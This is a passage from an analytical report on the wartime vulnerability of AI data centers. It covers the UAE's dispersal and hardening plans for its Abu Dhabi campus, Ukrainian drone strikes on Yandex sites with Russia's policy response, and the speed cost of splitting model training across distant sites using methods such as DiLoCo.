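The UAE had much more at stake in a joint AI campus with the United States in Abu Dhabi, which it had barely begun. The Emirati and U.S. presidents attended the unveiling of the first phase in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center, and calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

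Reuters reported on 11 September 2026 that the government was quietly revising this plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). Its six sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, all insisted on anonymity. Four of them said the 10-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials had begun their review soon after the first Iranian attacks.

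The revised plan combines dispersal with hardening. Officials were considering putting some data centers underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. They were also adding interceptors and jamming equipment to defend against drones and missiles. The plan was likely to include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

The first phase would stay where it was, with some added protection against air attack. Iran's armed forces had already threatened Stargate UAE in an April video that included a map of its supposed location, near an air base that hosts American troops. The location had not been public, but two people confirmed it to Reuters.

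G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review" to meet standards of security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making "good progress" on infrastructure with the UAE. Neither company confirmed or denied the dispersal. G42's answer is compatible with Reuters' report, because the first phase was going ahead and a review could change the later phases. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how much the changes would affect cost and schedule.

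Six weeks later the plan was still not final. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (26 October 2026) relies on Reuters for its account of the redesign, so the evidence still comes from a single report with several anonymous sources. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due by the end of the year. Construction across the Gulf had generally continued, despite some delays and much higher insurance costs.

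### Would spreading out protect it?

The original campus was already spread over ten square miles, so one drone could not put it out of action by hitting a single building. That is 6,400 acres, while even a spaced-out German aircraft plant covered only 30 or 40. Much of the benefit of moving to separate sites would come from giving each its own power supply and cooling, so that damage to one did not interrupt the rest. If the new sites shared the same few substations, the UAE would pay for dispersal, but damage to those substations could still interrupt several sites at once.

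Air defense favors concentration, because one battery of interceptors can protect many buildings on a campus, while ten sites far apart may need ten batteries. Spreading out makes most sense where defenses let some drones through anyway, or where the small sites are hard to find. Oracle seems to be relying on secrecy. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), Oracle executive Cormac Watters says the company has added a couple of data centers in the two countries in six months and is "reluctant to explain where they all are." Secrecy may help with small sites in ordinary industrial districts, but it is less promising for very large ones, since Iran has a map of Stargate UAE and Epoch AI has successfully tracked construction from satellite images.

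The cost of protecting data centers is uncertain. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), security consultants put advanced protection at up to 5 percent of construction costs. On a $30 billion project, that would be at most $1.5 billion, and less if the $30 billion includes chips. That estimate probably doesn't cover missile defense or a data center inside a mountain. Messerschmitt paid more than twelve times as much per square foot for its underground plant as for its forest factory. An underground data center would also need to remove heat, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat.

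Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that such measures are possible but make the economics of building in the Gulf "much more challenging." Even before the war, he opposed American companies building there, but his point about economics does not depend on that opposition. Gulf governments attract these companies with cheap power, and each added expense reduces that advantage.

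Amazon's experience gives a rough idea of how long an attack can close a data center, which helps in judging whether dispersal is worthwhile. Suppose that splitting one site into five reduces its output by 10 percent, as in the example of the firm making 100 machines, and that an attack closes one site for eight months. Splitting then raises average output if the chance of such an attack is above about 1.7 percent a month, or nearly one in five over a year. If splitting reduces output by only 5 percent, the threshold falls to about 0.8 percent a month, or less than one in ten over a year. A site that Iran has publicly named as a target could well face a risk above either level. In October Iran's security chief again warned that data centers would be targets if fighting resumed.

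Another option is to put the backup in a different country. A global cloud company can do this easily, as Amazon did, but a government running its own systems often cannot. Jesse Marks, who heads the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that Emirati officials were prominent in discussions of a "digital embassy," in which a state keeps servers abroad under its own laws. Estonia has stored copies of core government databases in Luxembourg since 2019. No Gulf state had such an arrangement by late October. The host must agree to house data it cannot inspect, and the state must trust the host not to look. A bank may also need its regulator's approval.

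### Planned and existing capacity

The UAE could consider dispersal fairly easily because most of its campus had not been built. Changing the site of an unbuilt data center can require new permits and grid connections and cause a delay, but it does not interrupt any working chips. Moving a finished one would stop its output and leave behind the parts that are hardest to move, such as the building, cooling plant and power lines. Officials could therefore spread out the later 4 gigawatts while protecting the first gigawatt where it stood.

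Much of the region's data center capacity could also still be redesigned. Figures from the property company JLL, cited by EnterpriseAM, put capacity in the Middle East at about 1 gigawatt, with 2.2 more under construction and 12 in planning, so almost four-fifths of the total had yet to be started. But the Emirati redesign will protect nothing until it is built, and like the German Air Ministry's plan of 1942, it could lapse, for instance if the war ends and investors prefer the cheaper campus. In Russia, officials faced the harder problem of data centers that were already running when Ukrainian drones hit them in October.

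The campus also seems to be largely for serving AI models rather than training them. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the first phase would be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf wants to serve regions beyond the reach of computing in the United States. Neither man ruled out training, but serving is easy to spread over separate sites, which may be partly why the government found dispersal acceptable.

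The redesign doesn't show how much a frontier training run, for one of the most advanced models, would lose by being split across sites. Stargate UAE, the part of the campus most likely to be large enough for such a run, is due to stay in one place, but it was also already under construction. Its suitability for such a run and the construction under way would each have been reason enough not to split it.

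## Russia: Yandex's data centers and the move to new sites

Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, whose services include search, taxis, food delivery and payments. Unlike most of the Emirati campus, these data centers were already running, and much of the Russian internet depended on them. Two also housed the supercomputers that Yandex used to train its language models.

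### The strikes

Russian forces had been hitting Ukrainian data centers for months. A July strike damaged a major one in Kyiv and forced several internet providers to suspend some or all of their service, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports in *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* that further attacks from 23 September damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies. Kyiv called its strikes on Yandex retaliation (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*).

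After the first strike it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the data center at Sasovo or the machine-tool factory whose former premises it occupies. After the next two, there was little doubt that Ukraine was targeting data centers. The capacities below come from the Ukrainian outlet NV's *«Поглупела и лагает»* (2026), and the descriptions of damage come from Yandex.

| Date | Site | Capacity | Damage | Supercomputers there |
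|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | 12 megawatts | Stopped completely | Chervonenkis, Lyapunov |
| 9 October | Kaluga | 63 megawatts | Several modules knocked out | None |
| 11 October | Vladimir | 40 megawatts | Stopped completely | Galushkin |

The outages left Russians unable to call taxis, pay in shops or open their email. They also affected supermarkets, news sites, St. Petersburg's airport and apps that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Some users of Yandex's payment service reported that their funds were frozen, and one said this left them with no money for food. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan also could not order taxis or meals.

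Ukraine soon attacked other operators' sites. On 14 October drones struck a data center that Sberbank, the state-controlled bank, was building at Balakovo in the Saratov region. Four days later they hit one near St. Petersburg that belongs to VK, which runs Russia's main social network. Both companies said their services kept working normally, but neither had much reason to admit a disruption. Later in the month drones attacked a site of the Federal Tax Service in the Nizhny Novgorod region.

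### Why six sites were too few

Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that Yandex had six large data centers, but the company's website lists only five. The sixth is probably a new site that Yandex planned to open in 2026 beside its older one near Vladimir.

Yandex had prepared to lose one of its data centers. It regularly shut one down as a drill and moved its load to the others, according to BBC News Russian reporting cited by Meduza. If six equal sites must still meet full demand after losing one, their total capacity has to be 1.2 times demand. If they must do so after losing three, total capacity has to be twice demand, and half of the equipment is surplus in normal times. Few companies would pay for that much spare equipment to guard against ordinary faults, which rarely close two distant buildings in the same week.

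Yandex's experience fits this arithmetic, although its sites were not equal in size. ua.news' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reports that a person familiar with the company's systems told The Bell that Yandex could lose one data center without critical consequences, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. After the third strike, Yandex switched its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies, to emergency operation. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this as a sign that Yandex had run out of spare capacity.

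A shortage of capacity explains only part of the disruption. Sasovo had about a tenth of the combined capacity of the three damaged sites, yet websites across Russia failed on the day it stopped. Many customers evidently kept their data or ran their programs only there, so spare machines in Moscow could not help them immediately. Amazon's customers in the Gulf had run into the same problem in March.

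The sites also lay within reach of the same attacker, partly for commercial reasons. In *Infrastructure updates*, Puzyrevskiy, the chief technology officer of Yandex's cloud business, says the new Vladimir site would be close enough to its neighbor to exchange data with it in under a millisecond. Banks and ticket sellers value the short delay because a database that keeps two identical copies has to wait for the second copy to confirm each change. Putting the copies a few kilometers apart keeps that wait short but leaves both within reach of the same drones.

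With more sites, Yandex would have needed less spare capacity. Twelve sites of half the size would have needed only a third more capacity than demand to withstand the loss of three. But an attacker who can reach all twelve could close more than three, so the owner needs enough spare capacity to cover all the sites the attacker can close before replacements open. Ukraine closed or damaged three in four days. Yandex took 13 days to open one new cloud zone, which it considered very fast. At those rates, six sites within range would all have been closed or damaged before the first replacement opened.

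Ukraine did not keep up that pace against Yandex. As of 12 October, according to Meduza, it had not attacked the company's other site near Vladimir or its two near Moscow. Yandex used what it had left to restore service.

According to Antoniuk, Russian media reported as early as 2023 that some companies were considering moving data from around Moscow to places east of the Urals, partly because of drones. In late August 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical facilities whose owners fail to protect them. But Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex in Ukraine, estimates that about 80 percent of Russia's data centers are still in and around Moscow.

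### Restoring data and services

Yandex recovered faster than Amazon had in the Gulf. It had restored its key services by the end of October, according to the business newspaper Ведомости's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), which summarizes the company's 2 December broadcast about the recovery. In the meantime, staff improvised workarounds, such as having taxi drivers take orders by telephone and receive the addresses by text message.

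How much data survived depended on where people had kept their copies. Yandex's file-storage service for the public kept copies of each file at different sites, so it could deliver a file as long as one copy was accessible. Engineers spent weeks rebuilding racks of drives. By 30 November they had restored access to 99.99 percent of the data and had confirmed no case in which every copy of a file was gone. Business customers of the cloud had to arrange their own backups. Yandex permanently lost 2.84 percent of their data, all of it from customers with no backup on its platform, according to Life.ru's *«Яндекс» вернул доступ к 97,16% данных в «облаке» после атак на дата-центры*. Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines.

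Yandex's preparation also helped. Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, said the company had moved its key systems to reserve sites it had prepared in advance, and that his ministry had helped it find more (ServerNews, *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках*, 2026). Yandex said it would not need to raise its capital spending in 2026 because it had already invested in reserve capacity. That is consistent with the minister's account, although much of the repair bill could come in later years. Yandex did withdraw its 2026 forecasts, which were for revenue growth of about 20 percent and 350 billion rubles of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (Inc. Russia, 2026).

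Yandex is now dispersing by duplication, spreading its cloud computing over independent sites in different regions of Russia, and plans to keep adding to them. This should work better than the old arrangement if the new sites really are independent and farther apart, but the company has not published their number or size.

Yandex resumed serving AI models well before it had restored everything else. Карымова (2026) reports in *Yandex Cloud* that by 14 October, three days after the last strike on Yandex, customers could again use most of the company's AI services, including its own YandexGPT models and several Chinese ones. Some functions were still unavailable, including the processing of large batches of requests and models that run on servers reserved for one customer. One kind of search request worked only between midnight and six in the morning, which suggests that Yandex had too few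 machines to meet daytime demand.

In November users complained on social media that the company's voice assistant had become slower and less accurate. A chip shortage could cause this, for example if Yandex had switched to a smaller model. But such complaints are weak evidence, particularly after news reports had given people a reason to expect poor service.

### Two accounts of the supercomputers

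The three supercomputers together have only a tiny fraction of the number of chips at the largest AI site. On Linpack, a standard speed test, Chervonenkis reaches 21.53 petaflops, Galushkin 16.02 and Lyapunov 12.81, where one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. They ranked 19th, 36th and 40th in the world in November 2021 and had fallen to 101st, 134th and 161st by June 2026, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). They use Nvidia A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 19.5 trillion such calculations a second, so the three machines must contain at least 2,600 chips between them. Real machines fall well short of their peak, so the total is probably nearer 4,000.

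The supercomputers still mattered to Yandex because Western sanctions make such chips hard to replace. The company did not disclose the machines' condition for more than two weeks after the first strike. On 26 October it said that none of them was damaged, and that it had removed them from their old locations and was installing them at new sites, where they would keep training language models and supporting its services. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) quotes the statement.

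T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, had given a far worse account, reporting that the strikes had shut down all three machines indefinitely. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which T-invariant said had carried soot into the racks and caused widespread short circuits. Cleaning could take up to six months and replacing ruined chips could take years, according to the summary of its investigation in ua.news' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026).

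| | Yandex | T-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the machines | Undamaged | Serious damage from soot |
| What would happen next | Installation at new sites | Up to six months of cleaning, years to replace chips |
| Return to work | No date | Indefinite |

Yandex had the best access to the machines but also strong reasons to reassure its investors and to avoid telling Ukraine that the strikes had worked. The soot explanation is physically plausible, because smoke can enter a building that draws in outside air for cooling. Puzyrevskiy describes the same method of cooling at the new Vladimir site. The smoke may not have reached these racks, though, because the fire may have been in another hall or staff may have closed the vents in time. Tom's Hardware judged from the size of the fire at Sasovo that the supercomputers had probably not survived. Allied photograph interpreters reasoned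 similarly from the state of the roofs at Schweinfurt and greatly overestimated the damage to the machines beneath.

The accounts also contradict each other less than they seem to. A company could call a machine undamaged if its chips still worked after cleaning. Yandex is probably right that most of the hardware survived, because it had little reason to find space and power for three wrecked machines, though it might have wanted to salvage parts. T-invariant was right to expect a long interruption. CNews noted that Yandex gave no date for restarting the machines. In November Life.ru still described them as being installed, and no report of a restart had appeared by early December, almost two months after the strikes.

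If any of the three machines starts training models again before April 2027, T-invariant's longest estimate was too pessimistic for that one. If all three are still idle by then, Yandex's claim that they were undamaged will be hard to believe.

### Why these machines could move

A person close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that the three supercomputers work independently, not as a single supercluster. Each has its own fast internal network and runs without waiting for updates from the others. Yandex could therefore look for a modest space for each one in a different place. Sasovo had only 12 megawatts in total and held two of the supercomputers, so any one of them needs far less power than a large modern cluster. An ordinary data center with a few megawatts to spare could probably house one.

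Because the machines are independent, the company can also restart them in stages. Chervonenkis would restore 43 percent of the combined speed, Galushkin 32 percent and Lyapunov 25 percent. If Yandex keeps them at different sites, as it says it will, a later strike on one would leave the other two working, whereas before October a single strike on Sasovo could have stopped 68 percent of the combined speed.

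Yandex lost little training time in the move itself, because both data centers had already stopped and the machines could not have run there. It therefore had less to lose by moving quickly than the German firms that took machine tools out of working factories.

A cluster of several hundred thousand chips would be much harder to move. Its owner could load the racks onto trucks too, but would then have to find a building with perhaps a gigawatt of power and cooling, and few such buildings stand empty. The owner could instead divide the chips among many smaller sites. That would save the hardware, but a training run that needed the whole cluster would have to stop, shrink or synchronize over long distances. Yandex did not face this choice because it already trained on separate machines, though this had always made its training slower. A run that could have used all three at full speed would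 take more than twice as long on Chervonenkis alone.

Serving users may also delay the return of training. Valery Stromov, who runs the division responsible for Yandex's assistant, said in September that an automatic system switches servers from answering users during the day to training at night, when few people ask questions. After the strikes Yandex had fewer servers for the same number of users, so it probably had fewer to spare for training at night.

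### The government's response

On 25 October the newspaper Kommersant reported that the Ministry of Digital Development had approved recommendations for protecting data centers. The recommendations sort important sites into three categories, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) and the Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*.

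| Category | What a failure would disrupt |
|---|---|
| K1 | Government functions, for an hour or more |
| K2 | Important regional or industry systems, for four hours or more |
| K3 | Mainly the company that owns the site |

Owners of existing sites should make them harder to see from the air and surround them with layered defenses, including reinforced structures, electronic jamming and anti-drone systems. New strategic sites should go underground or into bunkers. These measures are mostly hardening, and their value is uncertain. Russian authorities had already tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens elsewhere. Antoniuk cites a leaked document in which the oil company Rosneft conceded that such defenses could not guarantee a facility's safety from explosions or debris.

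On 2 November Putin signed a decree that temporarily allows foreign data centers to support Russian online services. A government commission decides each case with the agreement of the FSB, the domestic security service. The decree also requires owners of private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their space and capacity, and the ministry warned that the state could put its own managers in charge of companies that refuse, according to the magazine Эксперт's *Владимир Путин поручил составить план строительства ЦОДов в регионах угледобычи* (2026).

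The reserve makes every owner share the cost of spare capacity. If owners leave a tenth of their capacity idle, they must charge about 11 percent more for the rest to earn the same income. To replace all 115 megawatts at the three damaged Yandex sites, the government would need a tenth of the capacity of private data centers totaling 1,150 megawatts. It would need less in practice, because part of Kaluga kept running.

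Foreign sites would be safer from Ukrainian drones than anything near Moscow, but the government seems reluctant to rely on them. Ten days after the decree, Shadaev said he would rather see data centers placed underground than abroad. *Путин поручил утвердить программу строительства ЦОДов в Сибири* (2026), on the state broadcaster's site Вести.ru, reports that he has also said Russia should both spread its capacity out and bury it.

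The ministry also proposed giving Yandex and VK an extra year to pay profit tax and social insurance contributions due in 2027, and suspending tax inspections until the end of 2027. According to CNews' *Смещен с постов топ-менеджер, построивший дата-центры «Яндекса»* (2026), the ministry argued that this would free money for repairs and protection. The deferral would in effect be a loan, since the companies would still owe the money.

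### Coal regions and old mines

In late November the Kremlin published an order for a program to build data centers in coal-mining regions, above all Kemerovo in Siberia and Yakutia in the Far East. The government must approve the program by the end of 2026 and first report on it by 15 January 2027. Both regions are much farther from Ukraine than Moscow is, so the order could be read as a response to the strikes.

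The program predates the strikes on Yandex. Putin's order came out of a trip he made to Vladivostok on 2 and 3 September, a month before the drones hit. In December 2025 he had already asked for proposals to put data centers in remote areas rich in coal and gas, according to the state news agency ТАСС's *Путин поручил представить предложения по размещению центров обработки данных* (2025). The coal industry also badly needs customers. Russian coal companies lost a combined 178.6 billion rubles in the first eight months of 2026, and 20 of the 93 mines and pits in the Kemerovo region were idle by August, according to The Insider's *Путин поручил до конца года утвердить программу строительства дата-центров в угледобывающих регионах* (2026). The program probably began as a way to use surplus fuel, much as Britain's shadow factories began as a way to build more aircraft, and the strikes then gave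 another reason for it.

Ilya Seredyuk, the governor of Kemerovo, suggested on 16 October that operators use worked-out pits and quarries. He has since proposed disused coal mines too, where he expects cooling to cost less. Cost estimates differ widely, partly because they describe different kinds of project. All except the estimate for service prices come from The Moscow Times, as relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

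| Estimate | Who made it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Data center in a former mine | Eldar Murtazin, Mobile Research Group | 2 to 5 times the cost of a conventional one |
| Underground data center in general | Unnamed, described as preliminary | 30 to 40 percent more than on the surface |
| Prices of data center services after the new protection measures | Unnamed, in The Insider | Up to 10 percent higher |
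| Delay between Moscow and Kemerovo | Pyotr Istomin, CHINT Russia, an electrical equipment firm | Up to 70 milliseconds |

Murtazin's figure is higher because he includes power lines and fiber-optic cables into the mine, pumps to keep out groundwater, and staff who travel to a remote site in shifts. Daimler-Benz had similar trouble with damp and power in its gypsum mine. An underground hall near an existing power station and a city would avoid some of these problems, so the lower estimate may be reasonable for that kind of site. Neither estimate comes with a published calculation, and nobody has yet built one of these data centers in a Russian coal mine to check them.

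Istomin's figure for delay is easier to check. Kemerovo is about 3,000 kilometers from Moscow, and light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip takes at least 30 milliseconds. Cables do not run in a straight line and equipment along the way adds time, so 70 milliseconds is a plausible upper limit. A payment requiring ten successive exchanges between the two cities could then take 0.7 seconds, compared with less than a hundredth of a second between Yandex's neighboring sites at Vladimir.

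Istomin expects most demand to stay around Moscow, and the delay in reaching distant sites is a serious objection for banks. AI work can tolerate the delay more easily, because someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice another 70 milliseconds, and distance from Moscow does not affect a training run that fits inside one site. Coal regions could therefore suit AI better than they suit the payment and taxi services whose failure Russians noticed most in October.

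## What splitting a training run across sites costs in speed

Yandex could put its supercomputers in different places because each one trained models on its own. A company that wants several distant sites to train one model together has to keep the model's copies the same, and its chips may sit idle while data travels between sites. Published estimates of the slowdown at long distance run from almost nothing to a factor of 26. Most of the difference comes from what each study assumes about the cables between the sites and how the software uses them.

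### One training step at four sites

Suppose four sites each hold a full copy of the same model. At each step, each site runs its share of a batch of training text through the model and computes an update, which is a small change to every number in the model. The sites then average their four updates and apply the result before the next step begins. Engineers call this data parallelism. A single cluster synchronizes the same way. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, reports that cluster designers count on delays of a few millionths of a second and links of hundreds of gigabits a second.

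Clusters also divide work in ways that need much more frequent exchanges. A large model does not fit on one chip, so a group of chips holds each copy and passes intermediate results back and forth within a step. Engineers try to keep that traffic inside one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training cluster spread across several neighboring buildings, with each copy of the model inside a single building. Averaging updates between copies tolerates delay better than exchanging results within a copy. The four-site example extends this arrangement over longer distances.

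A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, has an update of 2 terabytes if each parameter takes two bytes. Four sites can average their updates efficiently by passing data around a ring. Each site cuts its update into quarters of 0.5 terabytes and sends one quarter to its neighbor, which adds its own version of that quarter and passes the sum on. After three rounds, each site holds the complete sum for one quarter. Three more rounds carry the complete quarters to every site. Each site has then sent six quarters, or 3 terabytes. In general, each of *N* sites sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the update, which is always less than twice that size.

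Three terabytes is 24 terabits, so with 20-second steps each site sends an average of 1.2 terabits a second. Synchronizing only every 100 steps would reduce the average to 12 gigabits a second, slightly more than a fast business internet connection provides.

These link capacities are enough only if the sites can send data while they compute. If the sites stop and wait for each exchange, a link of 1.2 terabits a second adds 20 seconds to each 20-second step, so the run takes twice as long. To limit the wait to one second per step, which lengthens the run by 5 percent, the link has to carry 24 terabits a second.

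### The delay over distance

Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometers of fiber, or 10 milliseconds there and back, which is 0.05 percent of a 20-second step. If each site is 1,000 kilometers from the next, the six rounds of the ring add about 30 milliseconds, which is still negligible.

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) reach a much more pessimistic result in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*. They simulated 8,192 chips in two data centers training a model of 175 billion parameters. With Nvidia H100 chips, training took about 26 times as long when the sites were 1,000 kilometers apart as when they were 0.3 kilometers apart. With the slower A100 chips, it took about 4 times as long, because each step spends longer computing, which hides more of the delay. Doubling the bandwidth in a smaller configuration hardly helped.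 They conclude that the best distance between two sites is 10 to 100 kilometers.

The simulated chips synchronize one layer of the model at a time, in many separate messages, and this probably explains most of the slowdown. Splitting the 2-terabyte update into 100-megabyte messages produces 20,000 of them. If the software waits 10 milliseconds for each message before sending the next, the waits add up to 200 seconds, ten times the length of the step. If it sends them all without waiting, the last one arrives only a few milliseconds later than it would over a short cable. The simulation also assumes that the chips compute at their theoretical peak speed, which shortens the steps and makes any wait longer relative to them.

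All four researchers work for Corning, a fiber manufacturer, and in their paper they favor a faster, hollow fiber that reduces the slowdown factor from 26 to 17. Their simulation gives good reason not to run ordinary cluster software unchanged over a long cable, but it does not show that a developer who adapted the software would be slowed nearly as much.

### Buying enough bandwidth

A training run split across sites can still synchronize at every step, as usual, if the cables between them are fast enough. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out what this would take for a run far larger than any so far. The cluster would draw 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, with 4,800 kilometers of fiber joining them in a ring. The cluster would train a model of 72 trillion parameters in 100 days,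 with about 5 seconds of computing per step.

Epoch AI's analysts set a target of no more than 250 milliseconds for each exchange, so that the run would take at most 5 percent, or five days, longer. Light takes 24 milliseconds to go around the ring. Sending the update in most of the remaining time requires a link of 6 petabits a second between each pair of neighboring sites, about 5,000 times the 1.2 terabits in the four-site example. The link has to be this much faster because the model is 72 times larger, the steps are a quarter as long, and the exchange has to finish in about a twenty-fifth of a step instead of a whole one.

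Even a link that fast would cost little compared with the AI chips. The analysts put the network at $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion. The 5 percent is a design target that no one has tested at this scale. It is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that the sites cannot compute during any part of the exchange.

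*GeoPipe* (2025), which reports a test on 64 Huawei chips at three data centers, calls dedicated networks between sites impractical because they are expensive and much of their capacity goes unused. The expense may rule them out for small projects but not for large ones, because most of the cost of a new cable is the trench, which costs the same however many chips it serves. Epoch AI estimates that cost at about $53,000 a kilometer. At Epoch AI's prices, a 10-megawatt site costs about $240 million with its chips, so 1,000 kilometers of new trench would add more than a fifth to the cost. For a gigawatt site, the same trench would add about 0.2 percent.

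Customers who rent computers usually do not get such links. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) notes that cloud companies' scheduling software typically keeps each training job in one region to avoid sending its data over long distances.

### Training apart and merging later

Instead of installing faster cables, developers can synchronize the sites less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each site starts with the same model and trains on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others. It then calculates how far each parameter has moved. If one parameter started at 1.00 and ended at 0.90, 0.94, 0.86 and 0.90 at the four sites, its average movement is −0.10. The method moves the shared model in the direction of the average,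 by a distance that depends on both this average and earlier merges. All the sites copy the result and start again.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reported that eight groups of chips, each training its own copy of a model and merging the copies periodically, did as well as fully synchronized ones while communicating 500 times less. Their models were small, and it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger ones. Averaging copies that have learned different things between merges can lose some of what each has learned.

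In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how this penalty changes with scale. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies that merged every 30 steps, and tuned the settings for each combination. They then used the pattern in these results to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

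| Model | Copies | Loss compared with standard training | Loss compared with DiLoCo on one copy | Extra computation to close the gap with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 billion | 2 | −0.1% | +0.3% | About 5% |
| 2.4 billion | 4 | +0.3% | +0.6% | About 14% |
| 2.4 billion | 8 | +1.1% | +1.5% | About 33% |
| 10 billion | 2 | −0.2% | None | None |
| 10 billion | 4 | +0.3% | +0.5% | About 10% |

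The 10-billion-parameter model did slightly better with two copies than with standard training. The gain came from DiLoCo's occasional merging step, which improves training even when there is nothing to merge, so a single copy trained with DiLoCo did equally well. A company with only one site could do the same, so the fairer comparison is with DiLoCo on one copy. The last column converts the difference in loss into computation, using Charles and colleagues' finding that loss falls with roughly the 0.1 power of model size when data grows in proportion.

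These percentages are rough, because a tiny error in loss produces a large error in the estimate of extra computation. The trends are more reliable. The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks slowly as models get bigger. For four copies, the extra computation falls from about 14 percent at 2.4 billion parameters to 11 percent at 4 billion and 10 percent at 10 billion.

Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth for a model of 671 billion parameters with 20-second steps, close to the worked example. To keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, standard training needed 687 gigabits a second, while DiLoCo, merging every 100 steps, needed 72. Synchronizing a hundred times less often cut the requirement only about tenfold, probably because sites using DiLoCo pause to merge, whereas standard training can send much of each update while still computing the rest. A later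 version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids most of the pause by sending one piece of the model at a time in the background.

### Tests in 2026

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes software that removes the remaining waits. The software splits the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one per step, so each is due for merging every 24 steps. Groups of chips send their pieces to a central program, the synchronizer, and keep training while it merges them. The team compared eight such groups with standard training on a model of 9 billion parameters. The model trained by the eight groups averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for standard training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2.

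The team then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread over the American West, Great Plains, Midwest and South. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports link speeds of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second between the groups. The run was about as fast as one using the same method in a single data center. Douillard describes the new method as more than 20 times faster than standard training over the same links.

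That factor of 20 is due more to the links' limited bandwidth than to distance. With four regions in a ring, standard training has to send about 290 gigabits per step for a model of this size, which takes about a minute at 5 gigabits a second. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived," because a developer planning a large run would arrange more bandwidth in advance. The stronger result is that the loosely synchronized run lost almost no speed on links that data centers often already have.

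*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained over the ordinary internet. Contributors could join and leave as they liked, and each had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They merged updates every 30 steps, compressing each update more than 146-fold by sending only the largest changes and rounding them coarsely. They stored the remaining changes locally and added them to later updates.

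On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1 percent, compared with 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in ordinary data centers on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower on some tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3). These differences don't isolate the effect of splitting the run, because the two models learned from different data and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Still, the model would have been very unlikely to score this close to LLaMA-2 if slow links had wasted most of its training.

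All of these runs are tiny compared with frontier training runs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The table uses that rule to compare some of the largest tests with xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest training run as of 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

| Test | Parameters | Tokens | Computation relative to Grok 4 |
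|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1/40,000 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo Team, simulated chip failures | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 1/17,000 |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1/1,000 |

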